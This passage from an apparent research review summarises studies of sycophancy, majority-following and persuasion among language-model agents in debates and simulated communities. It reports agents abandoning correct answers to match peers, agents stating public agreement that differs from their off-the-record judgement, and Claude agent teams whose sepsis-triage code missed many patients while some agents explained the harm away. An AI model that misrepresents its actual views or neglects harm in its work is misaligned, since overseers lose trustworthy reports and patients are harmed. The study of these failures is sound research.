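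An agent was most likely to give up a right answer when neither of the others shared it, and agents that had kept a right answer in the first round were less likely to keep it in the second. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models as judges, reports something similar. When three copies of Qwen3-4B disagreed at the start, the one with the right verdict abandoned it in 35–40% of cases. When all three started with the right verdict, the harness ended the debate at once, so none could abandon it. A team of Qwen3-4B and two weaker models scored 84.5%, compared with 87.8% for Qwen3-4B alone.

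Wynn and colleagues also tested whether an incentive to be accurate would keep agents from giving up correct answers. If agents give way because they prioritise agreement over accuracy, such an incentive should help, as payments for correct answers do in surveys of political partisans. The researchers told the agents that they would receive a payoff for each right answer and none for a wrong one, and that they should maximise the total. The agents lost as many right answers as before, and in many cases more. However, an agent that can't tell which answer is right can't act on this instruction, however much it prioritises accuracy. The result is therefore only weak evidence against sycophancy as a cause, but it shows that telling agents to be accurate isn't enough.

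### Sycophancy between agents

*Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (Yao, Shang and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent in a debate as sycophantic if it agrees excessively with another agent and puts harmony above the task it was designed for. A sycophantic debater abandons a right answer to match another agent's wrong one, and a sycophantic judge repeats a confident or well-phrased answer without assessing it.

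They measured this in three ways:

- The **disagreement collapse rate** covers debates that begin with a disagreement in which at least one agent is right. It is the share of these that don't end with every agent giving the right answer. If 100 debates begin this way and 60 end in agreement on the right answer, the rate is 40%.
- The **negative agreement rate** is how often an agent abandons a right answer while the agents disagree.
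- The **sycophancy score** is a rating from 0 to 100 by another model, GPT-5-mini, of how far an agent repeats the others instead of reasoning for itself.

The first measure counts a debate as a collapse even when one agent defends the right answer to the end and nobody gives in. When a debate has a judge, the measure records only whether the judge picked a wrong answer, so the rates with and without a judge aren't comparable.

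The researchers ran five-round debates between copies of Qwen3-32B, copies of Llama-3.3-70B and mixtures of the two, on CommonsenseQA and on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Pairs without a judge had collapse rates of 55–86% and were at best as accurate as the better of their models alone. Teams of three had collapse rates of 27–52%. On MMLU-Pro these teams beat a single agent by two to seven points, but part of that gain may come from voting rather than debate, because two correct agents can outvote a mistaken third.

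Adding a judge to the pairs lowered the collapse rate to 36–46%, which is only modestly better than chance. If two debaters disagree and one of them is right, a judge that chose at random would pick the wrong answer half the time.

Agents that gave up correct answers more often also had higher sycophancy scores (r = 0.90). This correlation is the main evidence that sycophancy causes the losses, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because the two measures overlap. GPT-5-mini was instructed to look for agents that changed their answers to match others, and an agent that drops its right answer for a partner's wrong one will usually fit that description. An agent may also change its answer because an argument persuades it or because most of the others agree. The others' answers usually arrive under the user tag, so user–assistant bias could contribute too, but the debate studies described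 here didn't vary the tag.

### Giving debaters and judges different roles

One possible remedy for too much agreement is to assign some agents the role of dissenter. Yao, Shang and colleagues wrote eight system prompts, ranging from a level 1 "troublemaker", instructed to put accuracy first even if it means disagreeing, to a level 8 "peacemaker", instructed mainly to please the other agents. They then tested two debaters with every combination of levels, including no assigned level.

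On CommonsenseQA, pairs of Qwen agents scored 83.6% without assigned roles and between 82.0% and 83.9% with them, depending on the combination of roles. Two peacemakers scored lowest. Mixed pairs of Qwen and Llama scored 81.0% without roles and between 79.0% and 82.1% with them. The largest difference between the best and worst combinations on either test was 5.9 points, for a Llama–Qwen pair on MMLU-Pro.

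The researchers recommend combining peacemakers with troublemakers, so that some agents object and others are willing to change their answers. Their results only partly support this. Among the mixed pairs on CommonsenseQA, two troublemakers did best, though the best team of three had one peacemaker and two troublemakers. The researchers also picked the best of 45 or 81 combinations using the same questions they compared them on, so the top score will be somewhat too high by luck. It is safer to conclude that a harness shouldn't tell all its agents to be agreeable. Adjusting their roles beyond that gained at most about one point over agents without roles in the CommonsenseQA pairs.

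How agreeable the judge was told to be made little difference. For some teams, accuracy on CommonsenseQA stayed at around 86–87% whether the judge was told to insist on correctness or to please the debaters. A judge chooses once, from a fixed list, and has no further exchange with the debaters. The debaters in this experiment had no assigned roles, so it doesn't show how an agreeable judge responds to a debater who argues aggressively for a wrong answer.

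Sycophancy scores were lowest in the first round and then rose, so the researchers suggest stopping after two or three rounds. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) gives another reason to stop early. In ten mixed teams of small models, accuracy rose from 84.6% to 87.2% after the first exchange and then stayed flat through the fifth round.

### What happens without peers

None of these results shows how much of the loss comes from the other agents. *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) compared debate with two controls. In each version, teams of ten copies of one model answered a question, revised their answers twice, and then voted. In the debate, each agent saw the other nine agents' answers and shortened reasoning. In one control, isolated self-correction, each agent saw only its own previous answer. In the other, it saw reasoning about unrelated problems.

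The control with unrelated reasoning was meant to isolate the effect of a longer prompt. But the inserted reasoning is coherent and may contain useful arithmetic or a helpful way of setting out an answer. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest random or shuffled text as a stricter control.

The table shows accuracy after the last round on GSM-Hard (school mathematics problems with awkwardly large numbers) and MMLU-Hard (questions from a selection of difficult subjects).

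| Test and model | One agent, one answer | Debate | Unrelated reasoning | Self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6% | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 24.7% | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% |
| GSM-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7% | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3% | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 53.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
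| MMLU-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 46.0% | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% |

Debate looks useful when compared with a single answer, which it beat in four of the six rows. It never beat self-correction, although the differences for Llama could be due to chance. It also used two to three and a half times as many tokens, because every agent has to read what nine others wrote.

Bertalanič and Fortuna attribute the losses to three separate failures: agents conform, they become fragile as the prompt grows longer, and the vote discards correct answers. Their controls support some of these explanations better than others.

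**Conformity.** They report that up to 85.5% of agents adopted the majority's answer, which they call modal sycophancy. The measure counts every agent whose answer matches the previous round's majority, including those that had already given that answer. In a control where the supposed peers' reasoning was about a different question, the rate on multiple-choice questions was still about 25%, as expected from chance with four options. In the team with the 85.5% rate, Qwen on MMLU-Hard, an average of 87.2% of agents already agreed before any exchange, and 90.1% agreed after the debate.

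On GSM-Hard, 67.6% of the Llama agents agreed on an answer after debating, compared with 46.5% after self-correction without peers. Accuracy was about the same in both cases.

The most extreme case is Ministral on GSM-Hard, where agents with a right answer lost it 70% of the time during debate, while agents with a wrong answer corrected it only 10.7% of the time. Showing agents unrelated reasoning lowered the team's accuracy by 17 points compared with self-correction, and showing them relevant reasoning from peers lowered it by another 11. Much of the damage therefore came from reading any other text at all, which looks more like fragility than deference. Qwen agents on the same test lost right answers at almost the same rate with peers (6.9%) as without them (6.2%).

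A harness setting, such as a low limit on reply length, can produce a similar pattern. When the researchers first ran Ministral on MMLU-Hard, they limited each reply to 350 tokens. The agents wrote longer replies after reading their peers, and by the last round the limit cut off 82% of the debate replies before they gave an answer. Debate scored 26 points lower than self-correction. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the difference shrank to 3.3 points.

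The researchers also counted how often at least one of the ten agents had the right answer but the team voted for a different one. On GSM-Hard, this happened to Ministral in 32.3% of debates. They present the measure as a harm of debate, but in five of the six combinations of model and test it was higher after self-correction. For Llama on MMLU-Hard, it was 24.3% with debate and 41.7% without. Agents don't communicate during self-correction, so their answers vary more and it is more likely that one of them is right but outvoted. Debate more often leaves the team with no right answer at all. At least one Qwen agent had the right answer to 87.7% of the MMLU-Hard questions after self-correction, but to only 74.3% after debate.

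### Isolated self-correction as a remedy

Self-correction addresses the losses in accuracy that come from reading peers' responses, whether the agent defers to them or loses track of its own reasoning. It can't supply a fact or an argument that the agent doesn't have. Bertalanič and Fortuna also tested whether showing each agent fewer peers would be enough. When each Qwen agent saw two others instead of nine, the debate on GSM-Hard used 8,251 tokens instead of 18,240, and accuracy was 59.7% instead of 58.8%. On MMLU-Hard, accuracy was 60.7% either way. Limiting the number of peers therefore saved tokens but didn't restore the accuracy of self-correction.

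A single agent with room for a longer answer used even fewer tokens. When told to work carefully and verify its result, one Qwen agent reached 66.7% on MMLU-Hard with 619 tokens, matching the accuracy of ten self-correcting agents that used 6,170. The same approach lowered Ministral's accuracy on GSM-Hard to 18.7%, six points below its score with an ordinary prompt.

The advantage of self-correction also depends on how the harness samples answers. At a higher temperature, which makes a model choose less likely tokens more often, self-correction lost its six-point advantage with Qwen on MMLU-Hard, and debate led by an insignificant 1.7 points. In a much larger comparison, Hao and colleagues had five copies of GPT-4o answer 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro. When the copies disagreed, they either reconsidered alone or read each other's reasoning once. Both methods reached 77.35% accuracy. Each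 was right on 107 questions that the other got wrong, but debate used 57% more tokens.

### Telling agents which of their peers are sycophantic

In the debates described so far, only the agents stated opinions. *Too Polite to Disagree* (Kasprova, Parulekar and colleagues, 2026) studied debates in which a user claimed that a wrong option was the answer to a multiple-choice question. Six agents decided over five rounds of discussion whether the claim was correct. The agents were Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Each saw the others' one-word verdicts but not its own previous verdict.

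Three metrics measure agreement with the user. The agreement rate is the share of all questions on which a model endorses the user's wrong claim. Stance-change sycophancy counts only questions on which the model gave a different answer when asked neutrally. Confident sycophancy is the average probability, on those same questions, that the model assigns to endorsing the claim.

Suppose a model endorses the user's claim on 30 of 100 questions, an agreement rate of 30%. When answering alone, it had chosen the same wrong option as the user on 20 of the questions, and it endorses the claim on 14 of those. It had chosen a different option on the other 80 and endorses the claim on 16 of them, so its stance-change sycophancy is 16/80, or 20%. The agreement rate also includes ordinary mistakes that the model and the user share. If the model gives the user's claim an average probability of 0.35 on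 the 80 questions, its confident sycophancy is 35%, and it came closer to endorsing many of the claims than you can tell from its verdicts.

Developers can use these three measures even where nobody knows the right answer, but all three concern deference to the user. Kasprova and colleagues point out that following the majority of one's peers is a different behaviour. An agent could score low on these measures and still give way to other agents in an ordinary debate.

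To reduce the influence of unreliable peers, the researchers scored each model on separate questions and then told every agent how the others ranked, from "least sycophantic" to "very sycophantic". Without these labels, the agents' accuracy fell from round to round. With labels based on how each model behaved alone, the majority's final accuracy was 10.5 points higher, and the smallest Llama model gained 22 points. Agents changed their verdicts to match the Qwen models more often and the small Llama models less often. The same labels produced a 14-point gain on 15 new subjects.

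Part of this improvement may come from a hint in the prompt, which mentions "the user's incorrect stance" when it explains the labels. This wording makes agents more likely to reject the user's claim, whatever the labels are. The user was wrong on every question, so an agent that always rejected the claim would have scored 100%. Random labels also generally reduced agreement with the user, but less than the real ones did, so both the wording and the information about peers seem to matter. A test in which the user is right half the time would show whether the labels make agents more discerning or only more likely to reject the user's claims.

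### When debate helps

Debate can spread a right answer only if at least one agent has it. Hao and colleagues looked at agents that had started with a wrong answer and kept it when they reconsidered alone. In 49% of these cases, the other four agents were all wrong too. The researchers then constructed sets of four peer answers to control how many were right. The agent's accuracy was 5.6% with no right peer answers, 14% with one, 61% with two and 89% with three.

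So a single right agent rarely convinces the rest, and when three of five agents are right, the vote would have been right without a debate. This helps explain why, on disputed questions, individual GPT-4o agents were right more often after reading each other's reasoning (45.9%) than after reconsidering alone (42.2%), while the group's accuracy was the same either way.

Asking a model several times and taking a vote achieves much of what debate achieves over a single agent. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, which tested 23 small models, three agents debating for three rounds beat one agent by 3.3 points on GSM8K, 6.6 on MMLU and 5.7 on CommonsenseQA. They did no better than a vote over nine independent answers, which takes the same number of model calls. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) finds only a slight average advantage of debate over voting, with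 many gains and losses that cancel out.

*Debate or Vote* (2025) turns this observation into a model of debate as a martingale, a process whose expected next value equals its current one:

E[*p*ₜ | the debate so far] = *p*ₜ₋₁,

where *p*ₜ is the probability that an agent is right after round *t*. In the terms used above, expected gains and losses are equal, (1 − *p*) × *g* = *p* × *l*, and further rounds change nothing on average. For copies of Qwen2.5-7B, this fits four of seven tests, on which average accuracy moved by about one point or less over five rounds. On the other three, accuracy fell, from 49% to 40% in formal logic. For those tests the model is too optimistic.

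The strongest evidence in favour of debate comes from Li, Liu and Yuen, who studied 6,525 debates among copies of small open models. If the harness had kept the initial majority every time, it would have avoided 251 losses but missed 804 corrections, lowering accuracy by 8.5 points. These models were often wrong at the start, which is when the accounting above favours debate. However, the researchers broke ties alphabetically, so some initial "majorities" were arbitrary picks among three different answers, and some corrections may only have replaced a bad pick.

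They also looked for a rule that would stop only the harmful debates. Nearly 60% of the losses began in the first round, so they tested cancelling a debate as soon as the majority answer changed. On a separate set of 1,255 debates with many losses, this rule prevented 74 losses but also blocked 56 corrections. For models that rarely had losses, it prevented none and blocked seven corrections. Early disagreement comes before both kinds of change, so the harness can't use it to predict which one will follow.

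In a follow-up, Li, Liu and Yuen compared debate with private revision, in which each of three agents sees only its own previous answer. Debate was more accurate in all 12 settings, by 1.4 to 4.8 points, which seems to contradict Bertalanič and Fortuna. Ties probably explain this. Three agents that revise privately can easily end up with three different answers, and the researchers counted those questions as wrong. When they gave ties the credit that a random choice would earn, the difference ranged from 1.6 points in favour of debate to 0.4 points against it. Most of the benefit of debate came from the agents settling on one answer. A developer can get much of that benefit from a random tie-break or a larger team.

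### Whether stronger models give up right answers too

Wynn and colleagues; Yao, Shang and colleagues; Bertalanič and Fortuna; and Kasprova and colleagues tested only GPT-4o-mini and open models of up to 70 billion parameters, all well behind the best models of late 2026. Bertalanič and Fortuna suspect that larger models conform even more, because 96.5% of their Qwen2.5-32B agents agreed at the end of a debate on GSM-Hard. But these agents gave up none of their correct answers in the last round. Debate still scored lower than self-correction (58.6% against 63.0%) because the teams stopped changing their answers and so stopped correcting mistakes.

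More capable models seem to give up correct answers less often. The table shows how often the majority answer changed from correct to incorrect in debates that Li, Liu and Yuen ran on MMLU-Pro.

| Developer or model family | Models tested | Right majorities lost |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 1 | 0.0% |
| Google | 2 | 0.3% |
| OpenAI | 2 | 1.5% |
| Anthropic | 1 | 2.2% |
| Meta | 1 | 8.5% |
| Phi | 1 | 10.2% |
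| Qwen | 6 | 25.1% |

The figures behind the Qwen average range from 5% to 48%. Some of the low figures are based on few cases. GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash each lost a correct majority answer only once in 200 debates. Model families with higher initial accuracy tended to have fewer such losses (rank correlation −0.82). On 198 graduate-level science questions, three copies of DeepSeek V4 Flash lost 10 correct majority answers and corrected 47 wrong ones, so debate can still help a capable model if the questions are hard enough.

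Reasoning has a similar effect. When the same researchers raised the reasoning effort of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b from low to medium, the share of correct majorities that its teams lost fell from 3.1% to 2.2%, but the share of wrong majorities that they corrected also fell, from 16% to 12%. The gain from debate shrank from 4.1 points to 2.4. In a small test by Bertalanič and Fortuna, the reasoning version of Qwen3-8B changed only 2–6% of its answers per round. Debate raised its accuracy on 100 MMLU-Hard questions from 86% to 90%, while self-correction raised it to 87%. On GSM-Hard, debate lowered its accuracy by one point.

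The tone of a debate between newer models can also be misleading. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026), committees of models, including three versions of GPT-5.6 and Qwen3.8-27B, discussed 50 opinion questions. Members declared strong agreement in 71–96% of their replies under friendly instructions, depending on the committee, and in 10–19% under hostile ones. Yet in 92–97% of comparisons, a member chose the same option at the end as at the beginning. These questions have no right answer, so the result can't show whether such models would abandon one. But it does mean that a polite transcript is poor evidence that anyone gave in, so researchers have to record each agent's answer before and after every exchange.

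## Whether agents agree through deference, persuasion or following the majority

Agents can reach agreement through deference, persuasion or following the majority. Suppose the seller in the bicycle sale first values the bicycle at $120 and later agrees that it is worth $100. The seller deferred if it only went along with the others and would still answer $120 if asked privately. It was persuaded if it changed its valuation because the buyer pointed out the worn brakes. It followed the majority if it changed its valuation because both the buyer and the mechanic said $100, whatever their reasons.

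Deference, persuasion and following the majority could all produce the same transcript. To tell them apart, researchers have to collect data the transcript lacks, or change one part of the setup and rerun the conversation.

| Explanation | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | Ask for a private answer as well as the public one | Only the public answer changes |
| Persuasion | Keep the partner's conclusion but weaken its argument | The agent changes its answer less often |
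| Majority-following | Keep the arguments but vary how many agents hold each view | The agent changes its answer more often as the number grows |

Only deference is clearly sycophantic. Agents in a debate are supposed to respond to good arguments, and an agent with no information of its own has some reason to trust a majority.

Comparing an agent's private and public answers is better at detecting deference than at ruling it out. If both answers change, the agent may still have accepted a claim merely because it arrived in a user message. Shapira and colleagues found that a user's false claim had about the same effect when only a private grader would see the answer.

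### Public and off-the-record answers

In *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching*, Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues (2026) collected a private answer at every turn. Two copies of a model discussed a decision for five rounds: whether to promote an employee, endorse a bill or submit a manuscript. Their assigned roles gave them reasons to prefer different decisions, but nobody told them to persuade each other or to agree.

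Before each public message, the harness prompted the agent for a private answer, which the prompt described as confidential. The harness left this answer out of the conversation, so the partner could not see it and the agent did not see it again. The agent produced the private answer and the public message from the same instructions and public history.

The researchers then varied the incentives of one of the two agents, the target. In some runs, the prompt gave the target a reason to agree publicly with its partner, such as an obligation to a sponsor or a grant that depended on the relationship. In others, the prompt added information that supported the target's own position, or added nothing. The table shows how often an agent's public decision differed from its off-the-record one, across ten models and 750 runs.

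| Information in the prompt | Target | Partner |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 2.8% | 0.3% |
| Supports the target's own position | 0.5% | 2.7% |
| Gives the target a reason to agree | 39.9% | 0.6% |

The clearest evidence of deference between agents comes from a run in which the target agent said off the record that it had "publicly aligned with the committee" to honour its sponsor's influence, although it still considered the evidence for promotion insufficient.

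When the prompt gave a reason to agree, the two decisions differed in about 9% of cases for Claude Opus 4.6, 60–67% for GPT-5.4 and over 90% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For some models, the kind of reason also mattered. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's decisions differed in 30.7% of cases when the reason concerned the agents' shared past, but never when it concerned their future.

Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues warn against treating the off-the-record answers as the models' true beliefs. A promise of confidentiality might lead a model to play a character with something to hide. But the harness included the same promise in every run, and the two answers almost always matched when the model had no reason to agree, so the promise alone can't explain the gap.

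The low rate without added information also limits how far the experiment applies to other simulations. Most simulated debates give agents no career to protect or sponsor to please. If those agents give way in public, their private answers have probably changed too, so a researcher has to look for another explanation for the agreement.

### Agreement with the statement under discussion

Cau, Pansanella and colleagues (2025) propose in *Selective agreement, not sycophancy* (*EPJ Data Science*) that agents agree through persuasion. They report that populations of agents consistently converge toward agreement, but that agents accept some opinions much more readily than others.

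In the preprint *Language-Driven Opinion Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulations with LLMs* (2025), 140 agents discussed the ship of Theseus, an ancient puzzle about whether a ship is still the same ship once its owners have replaced every part. The researchers chose it because it has no scientifically correct answer that the models could default to. Each agent held an opinion on a scale from 0 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). At each step, the harness picked two agents at random, and one tried to persuade the other. The listener could accept, reject or ignore the other agent's opinion, and moved one point toward it if it accepted.

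In half of the settings the statement was that the ship remains the same, and in the other half that it becomes different. When the initial opinions were spread evenly over the scale, the agents came to agree with the statement in both versions, so the same model reached opposite conclusions about the ship depending on the wording. Good arguments about identity can't explain both results, but they are consistent with a bias toward affirming whatever statement is under discussion.

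In the experiment, agents based on Mistral-7B mostly accepted opinions that favoured the statement and resisted even those that mildly opposed it, while agents based on Llama-3-8B accepted almost anything. Even Llama agents that agreed with the statement accepted a strongly disagreeing opinion every time. The preprint named "agreeableness and sycophancy" as the agents' main characteristics, whereas the published article denies that sycophancy or blind conformity is responsible. That denial fits the Mistral agents' selective behaviour, but the Llama agents' behaviour looks a lot like indiscriminate agreement.

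The best evidence for persuasion concerns fallacies, which are arguments whose reasons don't support their conclusion. The agents often produced fallacies, and Cau and colleagues report that these had a measurable effect on opinions. The most influential were fallacies of relevance, where the reasons have too little to do with the conclusion, and fallacies of credibility. If that is right, arguments do influence agents' opinions, and bad arguments can change them too.

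The persuading agents repeated themselves so much that it is difficult to separate an argument's effect from that of the opinion it supports. Only about 55% of the Llama agents' persuasive statements were unique when opinions were evenly spread, and only about 22% of the Mistral agents' were unique when the population started out divided between the two extremes. So far, there is better evidence for the bias toward the statement than for persuasion. A stricter test would give listeners the same opinion with a sound argument, with a fallacious one, and with no argument.

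The subject of a discussion can also bias agents' opinions. Cisneros-Velarde (2025), in *Biases in Opinion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Systems of Large Language Models*, had models discuss whether a project should get full, partial or no funding. Their opinions changed partly because of a bias toward consensus, but also because of biases toward caution about spending and toward ethical concerns. A researcher who saw only the final agreement could easily attribute the whole change to the agents' influence on each other.

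### A thousand agents and a meaningless choice

To study the effect of numbers alone, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia gave agents nothing to argue about. Their experiment appeared in *Science Advances* in 2026 as *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*. The preprint, *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024), describes it as follows:

1. Half the agents start with option *k* and half with option *z*.
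2. The harness picks one agent at random and shows it a list of all the other agents, under random names, with their current choices. The list leaves out the agent's own choice.
3. It asks the agent which option it wants to support and records the answer.
4. It repeats the last two steps until everybody agrees or until each agent has answered ten times on average.

The researchers replaced "yes" and "no" with meaningless letters because models strongly preferred "yes". Models still slightly preferred some letters, so the harness swapped the letters at random between steps. This precaution removes the bias that may have driven the discussions about the ship.

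The behaviour of nearly all the models follows one formula. Let *m* be the difference between the numbers of agents supporting the two options, divided by the size of the group. The probability that an agent chooses the first option is

P(*m*) = ½ [tanh(β*m*) + 1],

where tanh is a function that rises smoothly from −1 to 1, and β, which the researchers call the majority force, measures how strongly the agent follows the majority. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random. Suppose 30 of 50 agents support *k*, so that *m* is 0.2. The next agent chooses *k* with a probability of 60% if β is 1, and 77% if β is 3.

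When the majority force, β, is strong enough, a small lead that arises by chance grows until the group is unanimous. The β required is roughly half the natural logarithm of the group's size, about 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. For most models, β also fell as groups grew, so each had a size beyond which agreement became very unlikely. De Marzo and colleagues put this size at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's β was still above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group they tried.

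The result is least certain for the largest groups, because GPT-4 Turbo's time to reach agreement at that size comes from a single simulation. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, but more capable models generally followed the majority more strongly, which gives little reason to expect newer ones to stop.

Majority-following is the obvious explanation here. The agents gave no reasons, so they could not persuade each other. They had no memory and gained nothing by pleasing anyone. The prompt called the other agents "friends", but the most capable models behaved almost the same when the prompt was worded differently.

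The experiment doesn't show whether agents would follow a wrong majority, because neither letter was better than the other. In *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (2026), the science writer Eric Dolan mentions two follow-up preprints that suggest the same mechanism can make models adopt wrong answers and unsafe values.

### Communities that exchange reasons

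In most simulations, agents see each other's reasons as well as their votes. *Physics of Agents* (El, Paeng and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 10,000 communities whose agents exchanged both. A typical community had 32 agents, all based on the same small model, such as GPT-4o-mini or Qwen3.5-9B. The agents either chose between two answers to a mathematics question or said whether they agreed with a political statement. For mathematics, each agent had the worked solution to a different problem, so that their expertise varied. For politics, each had the profile of a person.

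In each of eight rounds, every agent sent its connections a short message with its position and one supporting reason. The harness had labelled each connection friendly or unfriendly, and it sorted the messages into two inboxes by label. The agent then read both inboxes and answered again, with no record of earlier rounds.

El and colleagues explain the results with a model of social pressure borrowed from the physics of magnets. An agent is under pressure when it disagrees with its friendly connections, and also when it departs from its own inclination on the question. It tends to move to whichever opinion puts it under less pressure, with some randomness. In simplified notation, the probability that it chooses the first option is

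P = σ(*w*_F *F* + *w*_U *U* + *g*),

where *F* and *U* are the balance of opinion among its friendly and unfriendly connections, *w*_F and *w*_U are the weights of these two groups, *g* is the agent's own inclination, and σ turns the sum into a number between 0 and 1.

The researchers estimated the weights from the agents' behaviour. For GPT-4o-mini on mathematics, friendly connections had a weight of 3.03 and unfriendly ones 0.18. Unfriendly connections mostly attracted agents weakly instead of driving them away, so communities seldom remained split into two camps. Agents also responded to more than the reasons they read, since messages with the same kind of content counted for much less when they came through an unfriendly connection.

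On new questions, the model predicted an agent's next opinion with a balanced accuracy of 75–86%. Always predicting no change would score 50%. The model also reached 80–82% in communities of 64 agents, half based on GPT-5.6 Sol and half on DeepSeek V4 Flash, so the pattern isn't limited to small or outdated models.

Communication improved the communities' accuracy on mathematics. With all four small models, more communities switched from a wrong majority to a right one than from a right one to a wrong one. Majority-following alone can't easily explain this, because it would reinforce whichever answer was ahead at the start.

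The researchers also estimated separate weights for connections that currently held the right answer and those that held the wrong one. A calculation from their figures gives a friendly connection with the right answer 11–17% more weight than one with the wrong answer. This advantage is small for any single message, but it applied to every exchange over eight rounds.

The most likely reason is that correct answers came with better arguments, which would mean the agents were persuaded. But the model leaves out the content of the messages, so it can't be used to confirm this. An agent that could nearly solve the problem alone might also switch to the right answer more readily, whatever reason its neighbour gave. Sending agents the same answers without the reasons would distinguish between these explanations.

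A change in one direction is not in itself a sign of good arguments. On the political statements, communities based on three of the four models drifted to the right, and El and colleagues suggest that communication amplified a bias already present in the models.

This experiment found gains, whereas several of the debate experiments described earlier found losses. The agents' varied expertise and the choice between only two answers may have helped, but nobody has compared the two designs directly.

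### Agents with opposed preferences

If agents act on their preferences, two agents with opposite preferences should often disagree. Mooney, Woldense and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?*, tested this with nine topics, from taxes and immigration to Coca-Cola and Pepsi. Before a conversation, each agent rated a statement on the topic from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). It also answered nine questions about how easily others change its mind. The researchers then paired agents for a conversation and had another model rate, from 1 to 5, how much they agreed by the end.

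Agents based on Qwen2.5-7B agreed less when their preferences were further apart. But even pairs with the most extreme difference, preferences of 1 and 5, had an average agreement of 3.5–3.7. Fewer than 1% of all conversations scored below 3, the neutral midpoint. The pattern persisted when prompts gave the agents a matching identity, such as "liberal Democrat" for a conversation about immigration.

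Mooney and colleagues estimated how much disagreement was missing by assuming that opposed pairs should disagree as strongly as like-minded pairs agree. This gives an expected score of 1.8, half the observed score. The assumption is debatable, because people with opposite views on taxes can have a civil conversation. The judge was also a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, and may have given too few low scores, although its prompt contained an example for each one. These objections cast more doubt on the size of the gap than on its existence. All seven small open models in the study failed this test.

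Persuasion doesn't explain the missing disagreement well. If it did, agents that described themselves as open to other views should have ended up closer to their partners. In tests of pairs with opposite preferences, only six of 28 other combinations of openness produced more agreement than the most stubborn one.

They also found that two agents who both disliked something agreed less than two who both liked it, by 0.62 points. Deference to a partner should raise agreement equally in both cases. The difference looks more like the preference for positive answers seen in the discussions about the ship and in the choice between "yes" and "no".

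With only two agents, there is no majority to follow, so deference is a likely explanation. But the study didn't measure the agents' preferences again after the conversation. Some may have kept their views and expressed them politely, like the committee members in Qian's experiment who declared strong agreement without changing their choice. A private rating after the last message would have shown whether their views had changed.

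### What fits an ordinary debate

In a debate on a factual question, agents exchange answers and reasons and usually gain nothing by pleasing each other. In groups of three or more, the evidence best supports majority-following as the explanation for agreement. Hao and colleagues found that agents seldom ended up with the right answer when only one of their four peers had it, but mostly did when two or three had it.

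An agent with two right peers had started out in a wrong majority of three, so the number of agents on each side would not by itself predict the result. The right agents may have made better arguments. The wrong agents may also have chosen different wrong answers, which would make the right answer the most common.

An agent that reads only one other answer has no majority to follow, and Gong and colleagues' tests with drafts give little support to deference or persuasion as explanations for agreement. An answer can apparently influence a model just by being in the prompt, even when no authority, majority or good argument supports it.

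### When no agent objects

Agents can also appear to agree because nobody raises a problem. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied this with five of Anthropic's Claude models. In the main task, a team wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. The two goals were incompatible, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

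A manager divided the work among eight programmers, who could not message each other. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases the team's program caught was 59 percentage points lower than when a single agent did the whole task. The drop was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and five points or less with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.1.

The programmers had no colleagues to please or majority to follow. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute the loss to diffusion of responsibility, where each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Teams tested the finished program on real data less often, so they were less likely to discover that it missed patients. Agents that did discover this were less likely to fix it, and some explained the harm away or treated fixing it as somebody else's job.

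To check this explanation, the researchers compared different ways of organising the team. They then recalculated the differences after accounting for whether any agent had tested the program, discovered the harm and tried to fix it. The differences should shrink if these behaviours explain them.

| Arrangement | Sepsis cases caught, compared with the ordinary team | Difference after accounting for the three behaviours |
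|---|---|---|
| One agent working alone | +24.1 points | +3.9 |
| Team with a group chat | +12.5 | +3.2 |
| Team with a safety lead | +26.4 | +6.4 |
| Team with a safety document | +15.2 | +14.4 |
| Team with both lead and document | +31.8 | +12.0 |

The manager made one of the eight programmers the safety lead, responsible for the safety of the whole program and allowed to change anyone's code. This role restored most of the testing and repair that a single agent does. The manager's document setting out the safety requirements hardly changed those behaviours, and seems instead to have made each programmer more cautious. Using both the lead and the document was the most reliable arrangement, while the lead alone worked unevenly with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.1.

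Neither telling every programmer agent that it was personally responsible for safety nor having the agents review each other's work closed the gap. A researcher who wants agents to object should therefore give one of them both the task of objecting and the authority to act on its objections.

One weakness in the evidence for the mechanism is that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had access to each run's result when it judged from the transcripts whether agents had tested, discovered or fixed anything. It had to quote evidence for every judgement, but access to the results could still have strengthened the apparent link between these behaviours and the result.

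The link was also weaker in a second task, a program that recommended news articles. There, the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7. Mythos Preview had the largest gap in the sepsis task but the smallest in this one, at three points. A model's behaviour in one team task is therefore a poor guide to its behaviour in another.

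## How agents lose their assigned roles and repeat each other in long conversations

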